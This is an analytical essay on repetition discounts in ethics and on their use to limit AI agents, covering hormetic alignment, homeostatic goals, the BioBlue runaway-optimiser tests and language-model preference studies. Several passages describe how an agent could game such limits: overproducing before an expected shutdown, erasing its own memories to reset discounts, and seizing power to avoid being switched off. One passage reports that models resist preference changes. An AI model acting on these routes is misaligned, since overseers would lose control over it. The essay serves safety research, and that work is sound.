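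Critics also argue that the discounting view should not be judged only by ordinary cases. If enough similar lives existed elsewhere, the view implies that one more deep and happy life would add almost no value, however much it meant to the person living it. MacAskill cannot dismiss all intuitions about such large numbers as unreliable, because he rejects the total view partly over the Repugnant Conclusion, which also involves vast populations.

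He also suggests, more speculatively, that lives that reduce each other's value might be, to some degree, parts of one life, and few people insist on separability within a life. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is a psychological connection between a person now and a person later, produced by a chain of causes. If the causes are unnecessary, someone might be connected to a very similar person far away in the same way that they are connected to their own future self. But someone who thinks that two strangers remain two people, however alike they are, has no reason to accept the suggestion.

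### Repeated harms

The discount has so far applied mostly to good things, but if it also applies to suffering, further suffering of the same kind counts for little. Suppose a world already contains 99 units of one kind of suffering. With the same curve, its badness is 99/100, or 0.99. Adding 100 more units raises the badness to 199/200, or 0.995, so more than doubling the suffering makes the world only 0.005 worse. A single pleasure of a new type, with a welfare of 0.01, adds 0.0099. Under this formula, adding both the pleasure and the 100 units of suffering is therefore better than doing nothing.

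The new victims would suffer as much as the earlier ones. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and regards the difficulty of dealing with very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the Saturation View. He could avoid the problem by discounting only good things and adding up suffering in full, but then a large enough harm would outweigh any amount of good. In the nine-cell world, good experiences can never bring the total value to 9, so 9 units of suffering would outweigh the best possible paradise. If the ceiling were a trillion, a trillion slightly bad experiences, each with a welfare of −1, would be enough.

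Tiny risks of suffering could also dominate an agent's decisions. Suppose the agent can create a paradise worth almost 9, with a one-in-a-million chance of also creating 10 million units of suffering. The expected harm is 10, so the agent should prefer to create nothing. This would be a problem for defenders of the Saturation View, since one of the view's main attractions is that it keeps tiny probabilities from dominating decisions.

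MacAskill also considers a limit on total badness that is much larger than the limit on total goodness. If badness could reach 90 and goodness only 9, a large and varied enough population in misery would outweigh any possible amount of happiness. But further suffering would still add less and less to the total as badness approached 90.

MacAskill has another reason for not simply adding up suffering. He imagines a Diverse Hell, in which everyone suffers a different torture, and a Uniform Hell, in which everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. He thinks Diverse Hell is worse, although its inhabitants suffer slightly less on average, but admits that this intuition is weaker than the one about good lives. Traditional pictures of hell usually contain many different torments, but Sisyphus's punishment seems terrible partly because he must roll the same boulder up the hill forever.

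Theories that limit total badness can treat vast additional suffering as almost negligible, even if they don't value variety. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the universe is empty and a 50 percent chance that it already contains enormous suffering. It can do nothing, or it can take an action that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is not. If total badness has a limit and existing suffering has almost reached it, the trillion lives add almost nothing to the expected badness, and the agent should act. MacAskill concludes that everyone must accept this kind of result, accept that tiny chances of vast harm can outweigh everything else, or stop maximizing expected value. A purely additive agent avoids the first problem, but it has to let those tiny chances dominate its choices.

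A single agent can face a similar choice over its own history. Suppose its favourite song is worth 10 on the first play, each later play is worth a tenth less than the one before, and every play harms a neighbour by 0.5. If the agent discounts only the music, it stops after 29 plays, because the next would be worth 0.47, less than the harm. If it discounts the harm at the same rate, the music always outweighs the harm and the agent never stops. After a billion plays, the harm adds up to 500 million, but the agent counts it as only 5.

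## The view that discounts should limit what AI agents do

A repetition discount can limit what an AI does even if it doesn't reflect what is valuable. Someone can think that every paperclip is worth as much as the first and still want a machine to act as if later ones were worth less. The standard example of the danger it is meant to prevent is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. If further paperclips soon lost their value to the AI, it would have little to gain from seizing a second factory.

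Discounting alone gives an agent no reason to stop, because each repeat still has some positive value. Under the 0.9 rule, the five-hundredth clip is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of the first, but an agent that can make it without giving anything up still gains by doing so. A designer who wants the agent to stop needs to give repeats negative value at some point, or give the agent other goals that it would neglect by continuing.

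### Hormetic alignment

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry and colleagues, 2025) proposes "hormetic alignment", which treats each repeatable act of an AI system as a dose with a safe limit, beyond which repeats count as harmful. Hormesis is the biological term for a pattern in which small doses help and large doses hurt. One of the paper's examples is a combined analysis of 12 studies that linked drinking up to 600 ml of coffee a day with a lower risk of depression, and drinking more with a higher risk.

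The limit comes from a theory of emotion by the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit. They proposed that a pleasant event sets off a brief, strong "a-process" that feels good, followed by a weaker, longer "b-process" that feels bad. Eating one sweet, for example, brings pleasure and then a slight dip in mood. If someone eats sweets all day, they start each one before the last dip has faded, so the dips add up and can outweigh the pleasure.

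In the model, each paperclip adds to a store that drives the a-process and halves about every 35 minutes. What drains out of it flows into a second store, which drives the b-process and halves about every 173 minutes. Each process has a maximum strength, and the maximum for the b-process is three times as high. The pleasant process therefore dominates when clips are rare, and the unpleasant one dominates when they are frequent. If the agent makes f clips a minute indefinitely, its net utility per minute settles at

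(50f)²/(1 + (50f)²) − 3(250f)²/(c² + (250f)²)

The first term is the a-process and the second is the b-process. The constant c sets how full the second store must be for the b-process to reach half its maximum.

### The paperclip simulations

Henry and colleagues imagined an office of ten people who need 0.015 clips a minute, or about one an hour. They adjusted c until net utility peaked at that rate, which happens when c is 12.4.

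| Clips per minute | a-process | b-process | Net utility per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 0.015 | 0.360 | 0.251 | 0.109 |
| 0.025 | 0.610 | 0.608 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.862 | 1.512 | −0.650 |

The safe limit is about 0.025 clips a minute, or one clip every 40 minutes, because any faster rate leaves the agent worse off than making none. The paper's text gives c as 9.2 for this simulation and 12.4 for the next, but it probably swaps the two values, since 9.2 would put the peak at 0.006 clips a minute and the limit at 0.009.

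In the other simulation, the office occasionally needs five clips at once. The researchers held the production rate fixed, varied the number of clips, and again adjusted c, this time so that total utility peaked at five clips. The limit was about 12 clips. An agent following this curve would make five clips, then wait for the b-process to fade before making more.

Henry and colleagues chose the parameters to put both peaks where they are. They did not measure how anyone feels about paperclips or test a trained agent. They suggest trying the method on Voyager, a language-model agent that builds a library of skills in the game Minecraft. They had earlier built a similar regulator for recommendation systems, meant to restrict harmful or polarizing content based on what a user has recently seen, but had tested it only in simulations.

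To cover more than paperclips, people would first build a database by setting the parameters for a few simple behaviours. When the agent considers a new act, it estimates the act's peak and limit from similar behaviours in the database. If none is similar enough, it asks a person. It then chooses the act with the best combination of peak and limit.

The curve limits the rate of production but not the total. An agent that keeps to 0.015 clips a minute makes about 7,900 a year for as long as it runs, even if the office no longer exists. The penalty for overproduction is also limited, so the discount restrains the agent only if nothing else rewards production. However fast the agent works, the a-process cannot exceed 1 and the b-process cannot exceed 3, so net utility never falls below −2 a minute. Suppose the agent also gets 0.01 for every clip it sells. At 300 clips a minute, sales add 3 and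 the discount subtracts 2, so the agent gains 1 a minute, nine times what it gets at the intended rate.

Timing is another weakness. Henry and colleagues note that because the pleasant process comes first, a calculation that stops too early makes every rate and batch size look better than it is. An agent that expects to be switched off within the hour could overproduce and avoid most of the penalty. Henry and colleagues also warn that some parameter settings produce curves that never turn negative, and that anyone who reversed the sign of the reward could make the agent seek out harm. Other researchers made a similar change to a drug-discovery program, which then designed lethal toxins.

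### Hedonic loops and homeostasis

The AI researcher Beren Millidge sees a better model in how people lose interest in food once they have eaten. The body keeps energy, temperature and water within healthy ranges, a process called homeostasis, and desires rise and fall with the body's needs. In effect, a reward is discounted as the need for it is met and regains its value as the need returns. An agent with goals of this kind aims for enough rather than as much as possible. Millidge thinks that would make it safer, especially if the acceptable range is wide, because an agent that can easily get enough has less use for money, power or control over other people.

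The way the loops work gives Millidge a second reason for hope. The hypothalamus, a small, ancient part of the brain, changes the goals of a much larger learning system many times a day without retraining it. In experiments, stimulating the right circuits made animals seek something they had only ever found repulsive. Even insects have such loops, so the underlying method must be fairly simple. If engineers could find it, they could change an AI system's goals while it runs.

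Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't allow this, because the program learns which actions are good for one particular reward. Millidge proposes learning a separate estimate for each basic reward and combining them when the agent acts. Suppose an agent at a fork estimates that the left path is worth 6 in food and 2 in water, and the right path 1 in food and 5 in water. When the agent is hungry, food has a weight of 1 and water 0.2, so the left path scores 6.4 and the right path 2. After a meal the weights switch, the scores become 3.2 and 5.2, and the agent turns right without learning anything new. The sum is exact only if the agent's later behaviour stays the same, and Millidge calls the evidence that the method works in large neural networks speculative.

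People rarely fight their own appetites, but they sometimes get around them, for example by vomiting after a meal so that they can keep eating. Millidge suspects that many people would remove the loops that make them tire of pleasures if they could. An AI system able to edit its own code might be able to do this.

There is some evidence that language models disfavor changes to their preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, some of which described a future in which the model's preference between two things had reversed. More capable models tended to reject large reversals more strongly. These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the researchers do not claim that today's models actively resist correction. Still, designers cannot assume that an AI system will accept a change in its preferences as readily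 as a hungry animal accepts that a meal will change what it wants.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that with a homeostatic goal, excess damages the thing the agent is pursuing. An agent meant to keep a room at 20 degrees fails if it heats the room to 40, whereas a paperclip maximizer with twice as many clips does twice as well. They would use targets for goals like temperature and diminishing returns for open-ended goals like money.

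### Several goals, none of which can dominate

Most proposals of this kind give an agent several goals and apply a flattening curve to each before adding them up. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If no single goal can dominate, the agent puts less pressure on any one imperfect measure.

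Their main formula treats gains and losses differently. In its simplest form, an amount x on one goal counts as

ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Suppose one plan scores 9 on the first goal and 1 on the second, and another scores 5 on both. Both plans have a plain sum of 10, but their transformed totals are 3.00 and 3.58, so the agent prefers the balanced plan. Losses count for much more than gains. A plan that scores 10 and −2 has a plain sum of 8 but a transformed total of −3.99, so the agent would rather do nothing.

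The logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can still make up for a loss. To make up for the −2, the agent needs a gain of about 595 on the other goal. Another version that Smith and colleagues tested uses 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well, which caps the utility from each goal at 1. With two goals, no gain on one can then make up for a loss of 0.7 on the other. But improvements beyond the first few units add almost nothing to the agent's utility.

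They tested the formulas in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it carries two. A dropped bottle breaks, and the agent's hidden score falls by 50. In 100 runs of 5,000 practice rounds each, agents using the logarithmic formula learned this task faster than agents using the best existing method, which gives priority to a safety goal until that goal reaches a set threshold. This is modest evidence, because the designers already knew what could go wrong and had written a goal for it.

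### Would such an agent know when to stop?

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 for having at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has counted 100 and is 99 percent sure of the count, so its expected utility is 0.99. A recount that made it 99.9 percent sure would add 0.009. After that it could buy a better camera, make a few spare clips, or guard the box against thieves. Each step adds less than the last, but if the steps have no downside, the agent always has a reason to take another.

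A small penalty for each step can stop the agent from recounting indefinitely. If the penalty is 0.001, the agent recounts once and stops, because the next improvement, from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, is worth only 0.0009. Because utility has a ceiling, nothing the agent does after the first count can gain it more than 0.01, so a penalty slightly larger than that would rule out drastic measures. No fixed penalty is enough for an agent that values every further clip in full. Even with a ceiling, the designer still has to include the penalty and make sure it applies to the measures that matter.

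Homeostatic goals have a further problem if the agent has to meet them for a long time. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each period in which a room stays at 20 degrees, and in each period there is a one-in-a-million chance that the heating fails for good. The agent can expect about a million good periods, or about two million if it halves the risk by taking control of the local power supply. The reward is limited in any one period, but over an indefinite life the agent has a strong reason to acquire resources and prevent anyone from switching it off.

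An agent that discounts each kind of object separately may also try to collect every kind, because each new kind, like each new song, raises the cap on total utility. If the first item of each kind is worth 10, the 0.9 rule limits paperclips to a total of 100, but a thousand kinds of object are worth up to 100,000.

The logarithm that Smith and colleagues use has the same effect. If an agent has 1,000 units to distribute, putting them all into one kind gives a utility of 6.9. Ten kinds with 100 units each give 46, and a thousand kinds with one unit each give 693. Hormetic limits on separate behaviours add up too. An agent that made a million kinds of office supplies, each at the safe rate of 0.015 a minute, would produce 15,000 items a minute. Safety therefore also depends on how different two objects must be to count as separate kinds.

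A designer can prevent this by fixing the list of goals in advance. The agent then has no reason to look for new kinds of object, but it also gives no weight to anything the designer left out. A limit on the agent's total use of energy and materials would address the danger more directly, without requiring the agent to value repeats less.

### Do language models' preferences show diminishing returns?

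Language models are the most widely used AI agents, and nobody wrote a utility function for them. Researchers have to infer one from their answers. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes that differed in kind and number, such as lives saved in various countries, and fitted a curve to the results. A logarithm often fitted very well:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of units, and a and b depend on the kind of outcome. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The total under the 1/k rule grows in nearly the same way, so the models' answers imply a discount under which total utility has no upper limit.

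The curve may reflect the method as much as the models. Mazeika and colleagues infer the distance between two utilities partly from how consistently a model prefers one outcome to the other. A model that reliably picks 20 lives over 10 but wavers between 1,010 and 1,000 will appear to have diminishing returns, even if it is only worse at telling large numbers apart. The models also compared different amounts at a single moment, so the study didn't test whether a model would value a second rescue less after carrying out the first.

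The shape of the curve can depend on how researchers ask for ratings. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, ratings flattened steeply as sums of money grew when models saw one sum at a time. When two models rated many sums together, the flattening almost disappeared, and a sum a hundred times larger got a rating 55 to 91 times as high. A similar task with share prices gave the same pattern.

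The models' choices were also close to additive. Five of the nine chose a gamble over a sure amount at least 94 percent of the time when the gamble paid more on average, and at most 10 percent of the time when it paid less. Most models took the sure amount when the averages were equal, a mild sign of diminishing returns. But no sum was larger than £12, and even a person with Bernoulli's view of money would treat such small amounts almost additively.

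Stated preferences may not reveal what a model will work for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of seven models' further choices among religions, animals, countries and policies. But Wang, Lobanova and colleagues report in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) that an attempt to use models' preferences to motivate better work had no reliable effect.

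In each trial, Wang and colleagues had a model choose between doing a certain number of items of one task and doing twice as many, then made it carry out its choice. For most tasks, the choices ranged from 5 or 10 items to 80 or 160. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Across 20 models, the shorter version was chosen more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of the same length, and the gap tended to be larger in more capable models. That trend was weaker but still visible when the researchers left out Google's Gemini models.

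This looks more like boredom than anything in the rating experiments, but it isn't clear evidence of a repetition discount. Writing eighty crossword clues is repetitive too, so the difference between the tasks must come partly from something other than the number of repeats. A model that disliked sorting words from the start would also choose the shorter list. To distinguish initial dislike from a repetition discount, researchers could let a model stop whenever it liked, or offer it a new task after different numbers of repeats.

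### Do language models stop when they have enough?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respect limits over a long series of decisions. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small, now outdated models. Each model played each of four simple games ten times, for 100 steps a game, and saw the full record of its earlier actions and rewards at every step.

In one game, two models each had to keep a level near a target while random changes moved it by −5 to +3 each step. Consuming raised the level and earned 1 point per unit. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly succeeded, and when the level was too high they waited for it to fall.

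Both models often failed when they had to manage two independent levels. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for several steps, then consumed more and more of the second resource. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, which brought a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000. The run ended with the level 10,978 above a target of 100.

Another game had diminishing returns built in. At each step, the model divided up to 10 units between two goals, and its reward for each goal grew with the logarithm of the total so far. It also lost points for imbalance between the totals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split but put everything into the first goal from step 11 onwards, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last 10 units earned 0.9 but would have earned 6.3 on the second goal, and it lost 460 points for the imbalance in that step alone. Telling the models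 to balance the goals improved their results, but GPT-4o mini still ended one such run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway maximizer. The behaviour looks similar, but a competent maximizer of these rewards would have stayed near the target and split its units evenly. In a harvesting game, GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake and took too little. The resource had reached its maximum of 20, and the model could have taken 5 units every step without reducing it, but it kept repeating a cycle of 2, 3 and 4. One of the researchers' explanations, that models start copying their recent actions and the instructions lose influence, accounts for both the escalation and the underharvesting.

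The researchers chose their published examples to illustrate types of failure and did not report how often each occurred. They tested two old models, with ten runs of each game, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would do. The results do suggest testing current models over long runs, since many of the failures appeared only after dozens of sensible steps.

The instructions in these games described the diminishing returns and the scores reflected them, but nobody had trained the models on such rewards. Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that developers usually combine different training rewards linearly, which can make it worthwhile to pursue one goal and ignore the rest. They propose applying a flattening curve to each reward during training, so that balancing the goals becomes the best strategy. They did not test a model trained this way.

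## Deciding what counts as a repeat

An agent needs two things to apply a repetition discount: a rule for sorting outcomes into types and a record of what has already happened. Either can change the agent's behaviour more than the discount rate does, and the main views differ on both.

### Types that are too fine or too coarse

Suppose an agent has 1,000 periods to fill with video games. Its favourite is worth 10 on the first play, 20 other games are worth 8 each, and every repeat of a type is worth a tenth less than the one before. The designer could count any change on the screen as a new type, each game as its own type, or all games as one type.

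| What makes a new type | What the agent plays | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Any change on the screen | The favourite 1,000 times, with one pixel recoloured each time | 10,000 |
| A different game | All 21 games, 47 to 50 times each | About 1,690 |
| Nothing, since all games are one type | The favourite 1,000 times | 100 |

If types are defined as finely as possible, the agent gets full value for trivial changes. A single pixel on an ordinary screen can show about 16.8 million colours, so the agent could keep playing a three-minute game for 96 years, recolouring one pixel each time, and every game would count as new.

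If all games count as one type, each play lowers the value of every game by the same proportion, so the favourite always has the highest value. After 50 plays, a new game as good as the favourite would add only 0.05, the same as playing the favourite again.

The agent therefore plays one game forever with either the finest or the coarsest types. It gains 10 in every further period with the finest types and almost nothing with the coarsest.

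Yudkowsky thinks people want to get bored with playing one level of a game over and over, but as MinibearRex notes in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* (2013), they don't want a new shade of pixel to make it count as a different game.

### Measuring similarity

Even if each game is a type, the designer has to decide whether a sequel with a few new levels is a new game. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2017) raises this problem for whole lives. He imagines a computer that runs the conscious life of a woman called Alice several times. If a second identical run adds little value, a run in which one pixel of Alice's visual field is briefly a different shade should add little too. Kent warns that an AI told only that identical lives don't count separately would probably fill the universe with small variations on whichever life was easiest to run.

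To prevent this, the designer needs a measure of how different two lives are and a rule for how value depends on that difference. A sharp threshold would not be enough, because the agent could make each variation just different enough to pass. A graded rule, like the one in the Saturation View, gives very little value to a tiny change.

The measure also has to track the right features. If it counts the share of pixels that differ, two screens of random static are almost completely different, so the agent can collect nearly full value by watching static. If it copies human judgements, it will depend on how things are labelled, as those judgements do. People tired of jelly beans faster when they were all labelled "jelly beans" than when they were labelled by flavour.

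A measure of distance between lives could also have unwelcome results for people who already exist. Kent quotes a song about doctors, lawyers and executives who "all look just the same", and notes that some measures might value such a group less than a more varied one. He thinks people could reasonably treat any two living humans as too different for this to matter. But he asks whether the same is true of two worker ants, two sheep or two flatworms.

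If the range of possible lives is suitably limited, a large enough population must contain near-repeats. Suppose each life is a point on a line one metre long, and two lives are near-repeats if they are less than a centimetre apart. The line can then hold at most 101 lives without near-repeats. Kent adds that the limit for real lives might be larger than any population the universe could hold.

### Counting lessons instead of outcomes

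Yudkowsky judges novelty by whether a person can still learn something from an activity, which avoids measuring distances between outcomes. *Complex Novelty* starts with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as a computer program and has altered himself to love carving table legs. He has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky can imagine carving one leg to learn something from it, but he finds Peer's life horrifying because Peer learns nothing new from the latest leg.

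Another of his examples is the Rubik's Cube. Someone solving one for the first time can discover several general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves nearly everything else in place. A second scrambled cube may still be fun, but it offers less to discover. A larger cube with four squares to a side also offers less to discover, because most of the ideas are the same.

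This is in effect a similarity discount on lessons. Suppose the first cube offers five lessons worth 2 each, and a larger cube offers the same five plus one more. The first cube is worth 10, and the larger one is worth only 2 after it, because only one of its lessons is new. A cube with repainted stickers is worth nothing, and so is random static once the viewer knows it is random. The agent gains nothing by recolouring a pixel, and nobody has to decide how different two colours are.

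What counts as new depends on the learner. More intelligent people exhaust a puzzle sooner because they learn faster. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer, the Greg Egan character who carves table legs, should become so stupid that every leg is a new challenge. But he thinks greater intelligence opens up more worthwhile problems than it exhausts. For example, a chimpanzee probably can't learn anything from a Rubik's Cube.

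Yudkowsky also hopes that the supply of lessons is endless, and points to the "busy beaver" problem in computer science, which is to find the longest that a program of a given size can run before it stops. For programs with one to five internal states, the longest runs last 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps, and no single method can work out the answer for every size. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive. One commenter doubts that solving another arbitrary mathematics problem is any better than carving another table leg.

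The test works better for puzzles than for art. Someone who knows a song by heart learns little from another play, but many people enjoy songs they have played daily for months. Yudkowsky also imagines collecting every story ever told and keeping only one for each moral, to estimate how much there is to learn, not how much each story is worth. An agent that used this rule to value stories would keep one tragedy about young lovers from feuding families and count all the others as repeats. The designer could treat characters and style as lessons too, but would then have to decide how different two characters must be, which brings back the problem of similarity.

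Friendship is a harder case. People often learn more from an evening with an interesting stranger than from one with a friend of thirty years. An agent that valued company only for what it could learn would keep replacing its friends as it got to know them. A defender of the test could answer that friends change, so there is always something new to learn about them. But a friend with dementia may tell the same story at every visit, and few people would say the visits lose their value because of it.

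Yudkowsky could exempt friendship, like breathing and thinking. The designer would then have to list the exceptions in advance, and anything missing from the list would lose its value once the agent had mastered it. A commenter on the post defends the plain pleasure of making things, asking whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve even four legs to make a table.

### Does an exact copy add anything?

When an experience is copied exactly, the question is whether a second experience exists at all, not whether the two are similar enough. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the view that they produce two experiences that feel the same Duplication, and the view that they produce only one Unification.

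Bostrom argues for Duplication. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so avoiding pain would be no reason not to make the copy. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible brain state probably already exists somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any new pain or pleasure.

Unification would also make a person's experience depend on the brain states of distant strangers. In Bostrom's example, a brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never existed anywhere else, and stop two minutes later, when it enters a state that some other brain has already been in.

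Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Someone swaps small parts between the brains, one at a time, until all their matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you don't move across the table at any step, but you end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two experiences at every stage, and that it makes no difference which brain we say has moved.

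A better argument for Unification is that copies are hard to count. Kent asks whether a computer runs a program once or several times, since we can think of each wire as several thinner wires side by side. If only information processing matters for consciousness, the number of wires should not matter. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a similar "Ignore-Copies view", which holds that the number of physical copies cannot matter because it is not well defined.

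Bostrom tries to count minds by imagining a computer split in stages. He first pictures a plane running down the middle of every wire, then adds insulation along the plane, then moves the two halves apart. Picturing the plane changes nothing, and the halves already work independently before they move. So he thinks the second mind appears with the insulation, because from then on each half could respond to different inputs.

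Bostrom concludes that there can be a fraction of an extra mind if the insulation leaks at random. The formulas could handle fractions. Under the 0.9 rule, one and a half copies of an experience worth 10 are worth 14.6 in total. But the idea is strange enough that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists this "slicing problem" among the challenges to the view that digital computers can be conscious.

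If Unification is true, an exact repeat adds nothing, even for an agent with additive utility. This would also hold for repeats over time if the mind returned to exactly the same state, including its memories, before each one. Yudkowsky's mind that replays one perfect experience until the end of time would then have that experience only once. If Duplication is true, each replay is another experience, and the agent needs a separate reason to count it for less.

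### How much is a second Alice worth?

Kent distinguishes two views about running Alice's life again. On "replication futility", the second run adds nothing. On "replication inferiority", it adds something, but less than a different person's life would. The usual explanation for diminishing returns is that people get tired of a good, such as oranges. This does not support either view, because Alice can't get tired of her life when no run includes a memory of the others.

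Kent still finds a universe with a billion identical Alices less good than one with a billion different people. He would be grateful for an extra year of life, but only mildly grateful to learn that a computer would also replay that year elsewhere. He also considers that it may be unjust to give Alice a billion lives when a billion people could have had one each, even if every run benefits her equally. Fairness is therefore a reason to prefer different people even if variety has no value of its own.

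In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai tests the same intuition with a gamble. All of humanity lives in a simulation that runs identically on 100 computers. The owners can either keep one copy running for certain or take a 1 percent chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise lose everything. An additive agent that counts every copy is indifferent. Dai prefers the certain option and guesses that most people would too.

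How strongly someone should prefer the certain copy depends on the discount. Under the 1/k rule, 100 copies are worth only 5.2 times as much as one, so the certain copy is worth about 19 times as much as the gamble. Under the Saturation View, if it takes a trillion copies to reach half the maximum value, the certain copy is better by only one part in ten billion. Anyone who strongly prefers the certain copy therefore either wants a much steeper discount than MacAskill does or has another reason for preferring it.

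That other reason could be caution. One commenter would often choose a certain gain over a 1 percent chance of a hundred times as much, even without any copies. A better test would also ask about 100 different civilizations. If people preferred just as strongly to save one of those for certain, we could learn nothing about copies from their answers.

Dai sees a further difficulty in his own preference. On some theories of physics, each person has copies in other branches of reality. If extra copies add little value, people should hardly care about dying as long as some of those copies live on. Dai doubts that the intuition applies in this case, but has no theory of when it should stop applying.

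### "Answer to Job"

The blogger Scott Alexander combined Unification with additive utility in a short story, *Answer to Job* (2015). Job asks God why he made a world with so much evil. God replies that he had already made a perfectly happy world, and that an exact copy would add nobody, because two people with identical experiences are one person. So he made every possible variation of that world, including one with a cube-shaped sun. When he ran out of perfect worlds, he made worlds with a little evil, and then worlds with a great deal, as long as their happiness outweighed their suffering.

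God in the story can make everything, so he never has to choose between worlds. In his replies to Forethought readers, MacAskill points out that an agent with limited resources would instead create a huge number of almost identical lives that differ only in unimportant details. He tried basing the Saturation View on Unification, but this result is the sort of monoculture he wanted to avoid.

The table shows what a second life would add if the first was worth 10.

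| View | Exact copy | Copy with one background colour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive utility with Duplication | 10 | 10 |
| Additive utility with Unification, as in the story | 0 | About 10 |
| Replication futility | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Saturation View | Just under 10 | Just under 10 |

Only the combination in the story treats the two copies very differently. Someone who finds so large a difference implausible can reject that combination without deciding how steep a discount should be.

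An agent that can copy itself also needs a rule for whose past experiences count. Suppose a song is worth 10 on the first play and the agent uses the 0.9 rule. Ten copies that each start with an empty record can together get up to 1,000 from the song, but only up to 100 if they share one record.

### Does forgetting make an old pleasure new?

An agent can also get an empty record by forgetting. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel answers Williams's worry about boredom with an example from a Neil Gaiman story, in which ornamental carp have a memory of about thirty seconds and are surprised by everything they meet in their pool. A human brain has limited capacity, so anyone who lived long enough would forget almost everything and could enjoy it all again. Schwitzgebel thinks they could remain the same person if they kept their personality and a few core memories.

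Schwitzgebel is less sure how big the pool should be. An immortal could have a wide range of experiences before forgetting them, or relive a single peak moment. He says he doesn't know what would settle the choice.

A discount based on past events can look harsh, as one real case shows. An acquaintance of Schwitzgebel's had a mother with severe amnesia who kept begging to go to Las Vegas, saying she never got to go anymore. Her son took her, and on the day they returned she begged to go again. If she enjoyed every trip as much as the first, it seems unfair to her to count the fifth trip for much less.

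But a discount based on memory has the opposite problem, because it misses repeats that the agent has forgotten. Schwitzgebel also wrote a story about a man who relives the same wonderful moment of dancing, with minor variations, for what feels like a billion years. The man never remembers having done it before, so every replay would count in full.

An artificial agent might be able to erase its memories deliberately. Suppose it has one song worth 10, uses the 0.9 rule, and loses 5 each time it erases its memory of the song. If its score depends on how many plays it remembers, it does best to erase that memory after every third play. Each cycle brings 10 + 9 + 8.1 − 5 = 22.1, or about 7.4 per period. Over 1,000 periods it gets about 7,370, compared with 100 if it never erases anything.

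If the agent's score depends on how many times a song has actually been played, the agent would give up 5 for no benefit by erasing its memory of those plays. After 500 plays, the next will be the 501st whatever the agent remembers. The agent also has a reason to protect its memory, because a false count might lead it to waste time on a song that now adds little to its score.

Yudkowsky's test can fail in the same way if a lesson counts as new whenever the agent doesn't currently know it. He writes that "you can't have the same stroke of genius twice", but someone who had forgotten the first one could. An agent could solve the Rubik's Cube, erase what it had learned, and start again. To prevent this, the designer would have to count only lessons the agent had never learned before.

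Deliberate forgetting sometimes seems less empty. In a 2014 essay, Alexander imagines all-powerful descendants of humanity for whom everything has become easy. Some make themselves forget their powers and live ordinary human lives so that they can face real uncertainty again. This may be more appealing than replaying a song because a whole life contains much more.

### Endless repetition or becoming someone else

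Schwitzgebel argues that an endless life leads to a dilemma. If an immortal's mind stays the same size, it has only a finite number of noticeably different states, so it must eventually repeat its experiences. It will not remember having had them before, because its memory is part of its state. If the immortal instead keeps having new experiences, it must keep expanding, and it may eventually become so unlike its earlier self that the earlier self has no more reason to care about it than about a stranger.

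The dilemma applies only to endless lives. Schwitzgebel allows for a brain with 100 trillion neurons, each of which can be in 100 trillion states, which gives 10 to the power of 1.4 quadrillion possible combinations. An agent that lives for a billion periods could go through only a negligible share of them. It also doesn't have to forget how often it has played a song, since a computer needs only 30 binary digits to count to a billion.

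Perry (2013), in *Deconstructing Deathism*, answers an earlier version of the dilemma by George Hart. He accepts that an immortal would have to keep growing, but thinks that it could preserve its early self by regularly reviewing old memories. In one of his schedules, the share of reviewing time for the nth century of life is

c × (1/(n + c − 1) − 1/(n + c))

where c is any positive number. The shares never add up to more than 100 percent, however long the person lives. With c = 10, the first century gets about 9 percent of the time forever, and the fortieth gets about 0.4 percent. The plan requires ever more storage, and Perry grants that nobody knows whether the universe can supply it.

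The plan also conflicts with a repetition discount. The records of the first century are finite, so the immortal would have to review them repeatedly. Under the 0.9 rule, these reviews would soon be worth almost nothing, and the immortal would stop doing them if they took time away from anything better. An agent that needs its memories in order to remain the same individual would have to exempt remembering from the discount.

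### Would an agent keep its own discount?

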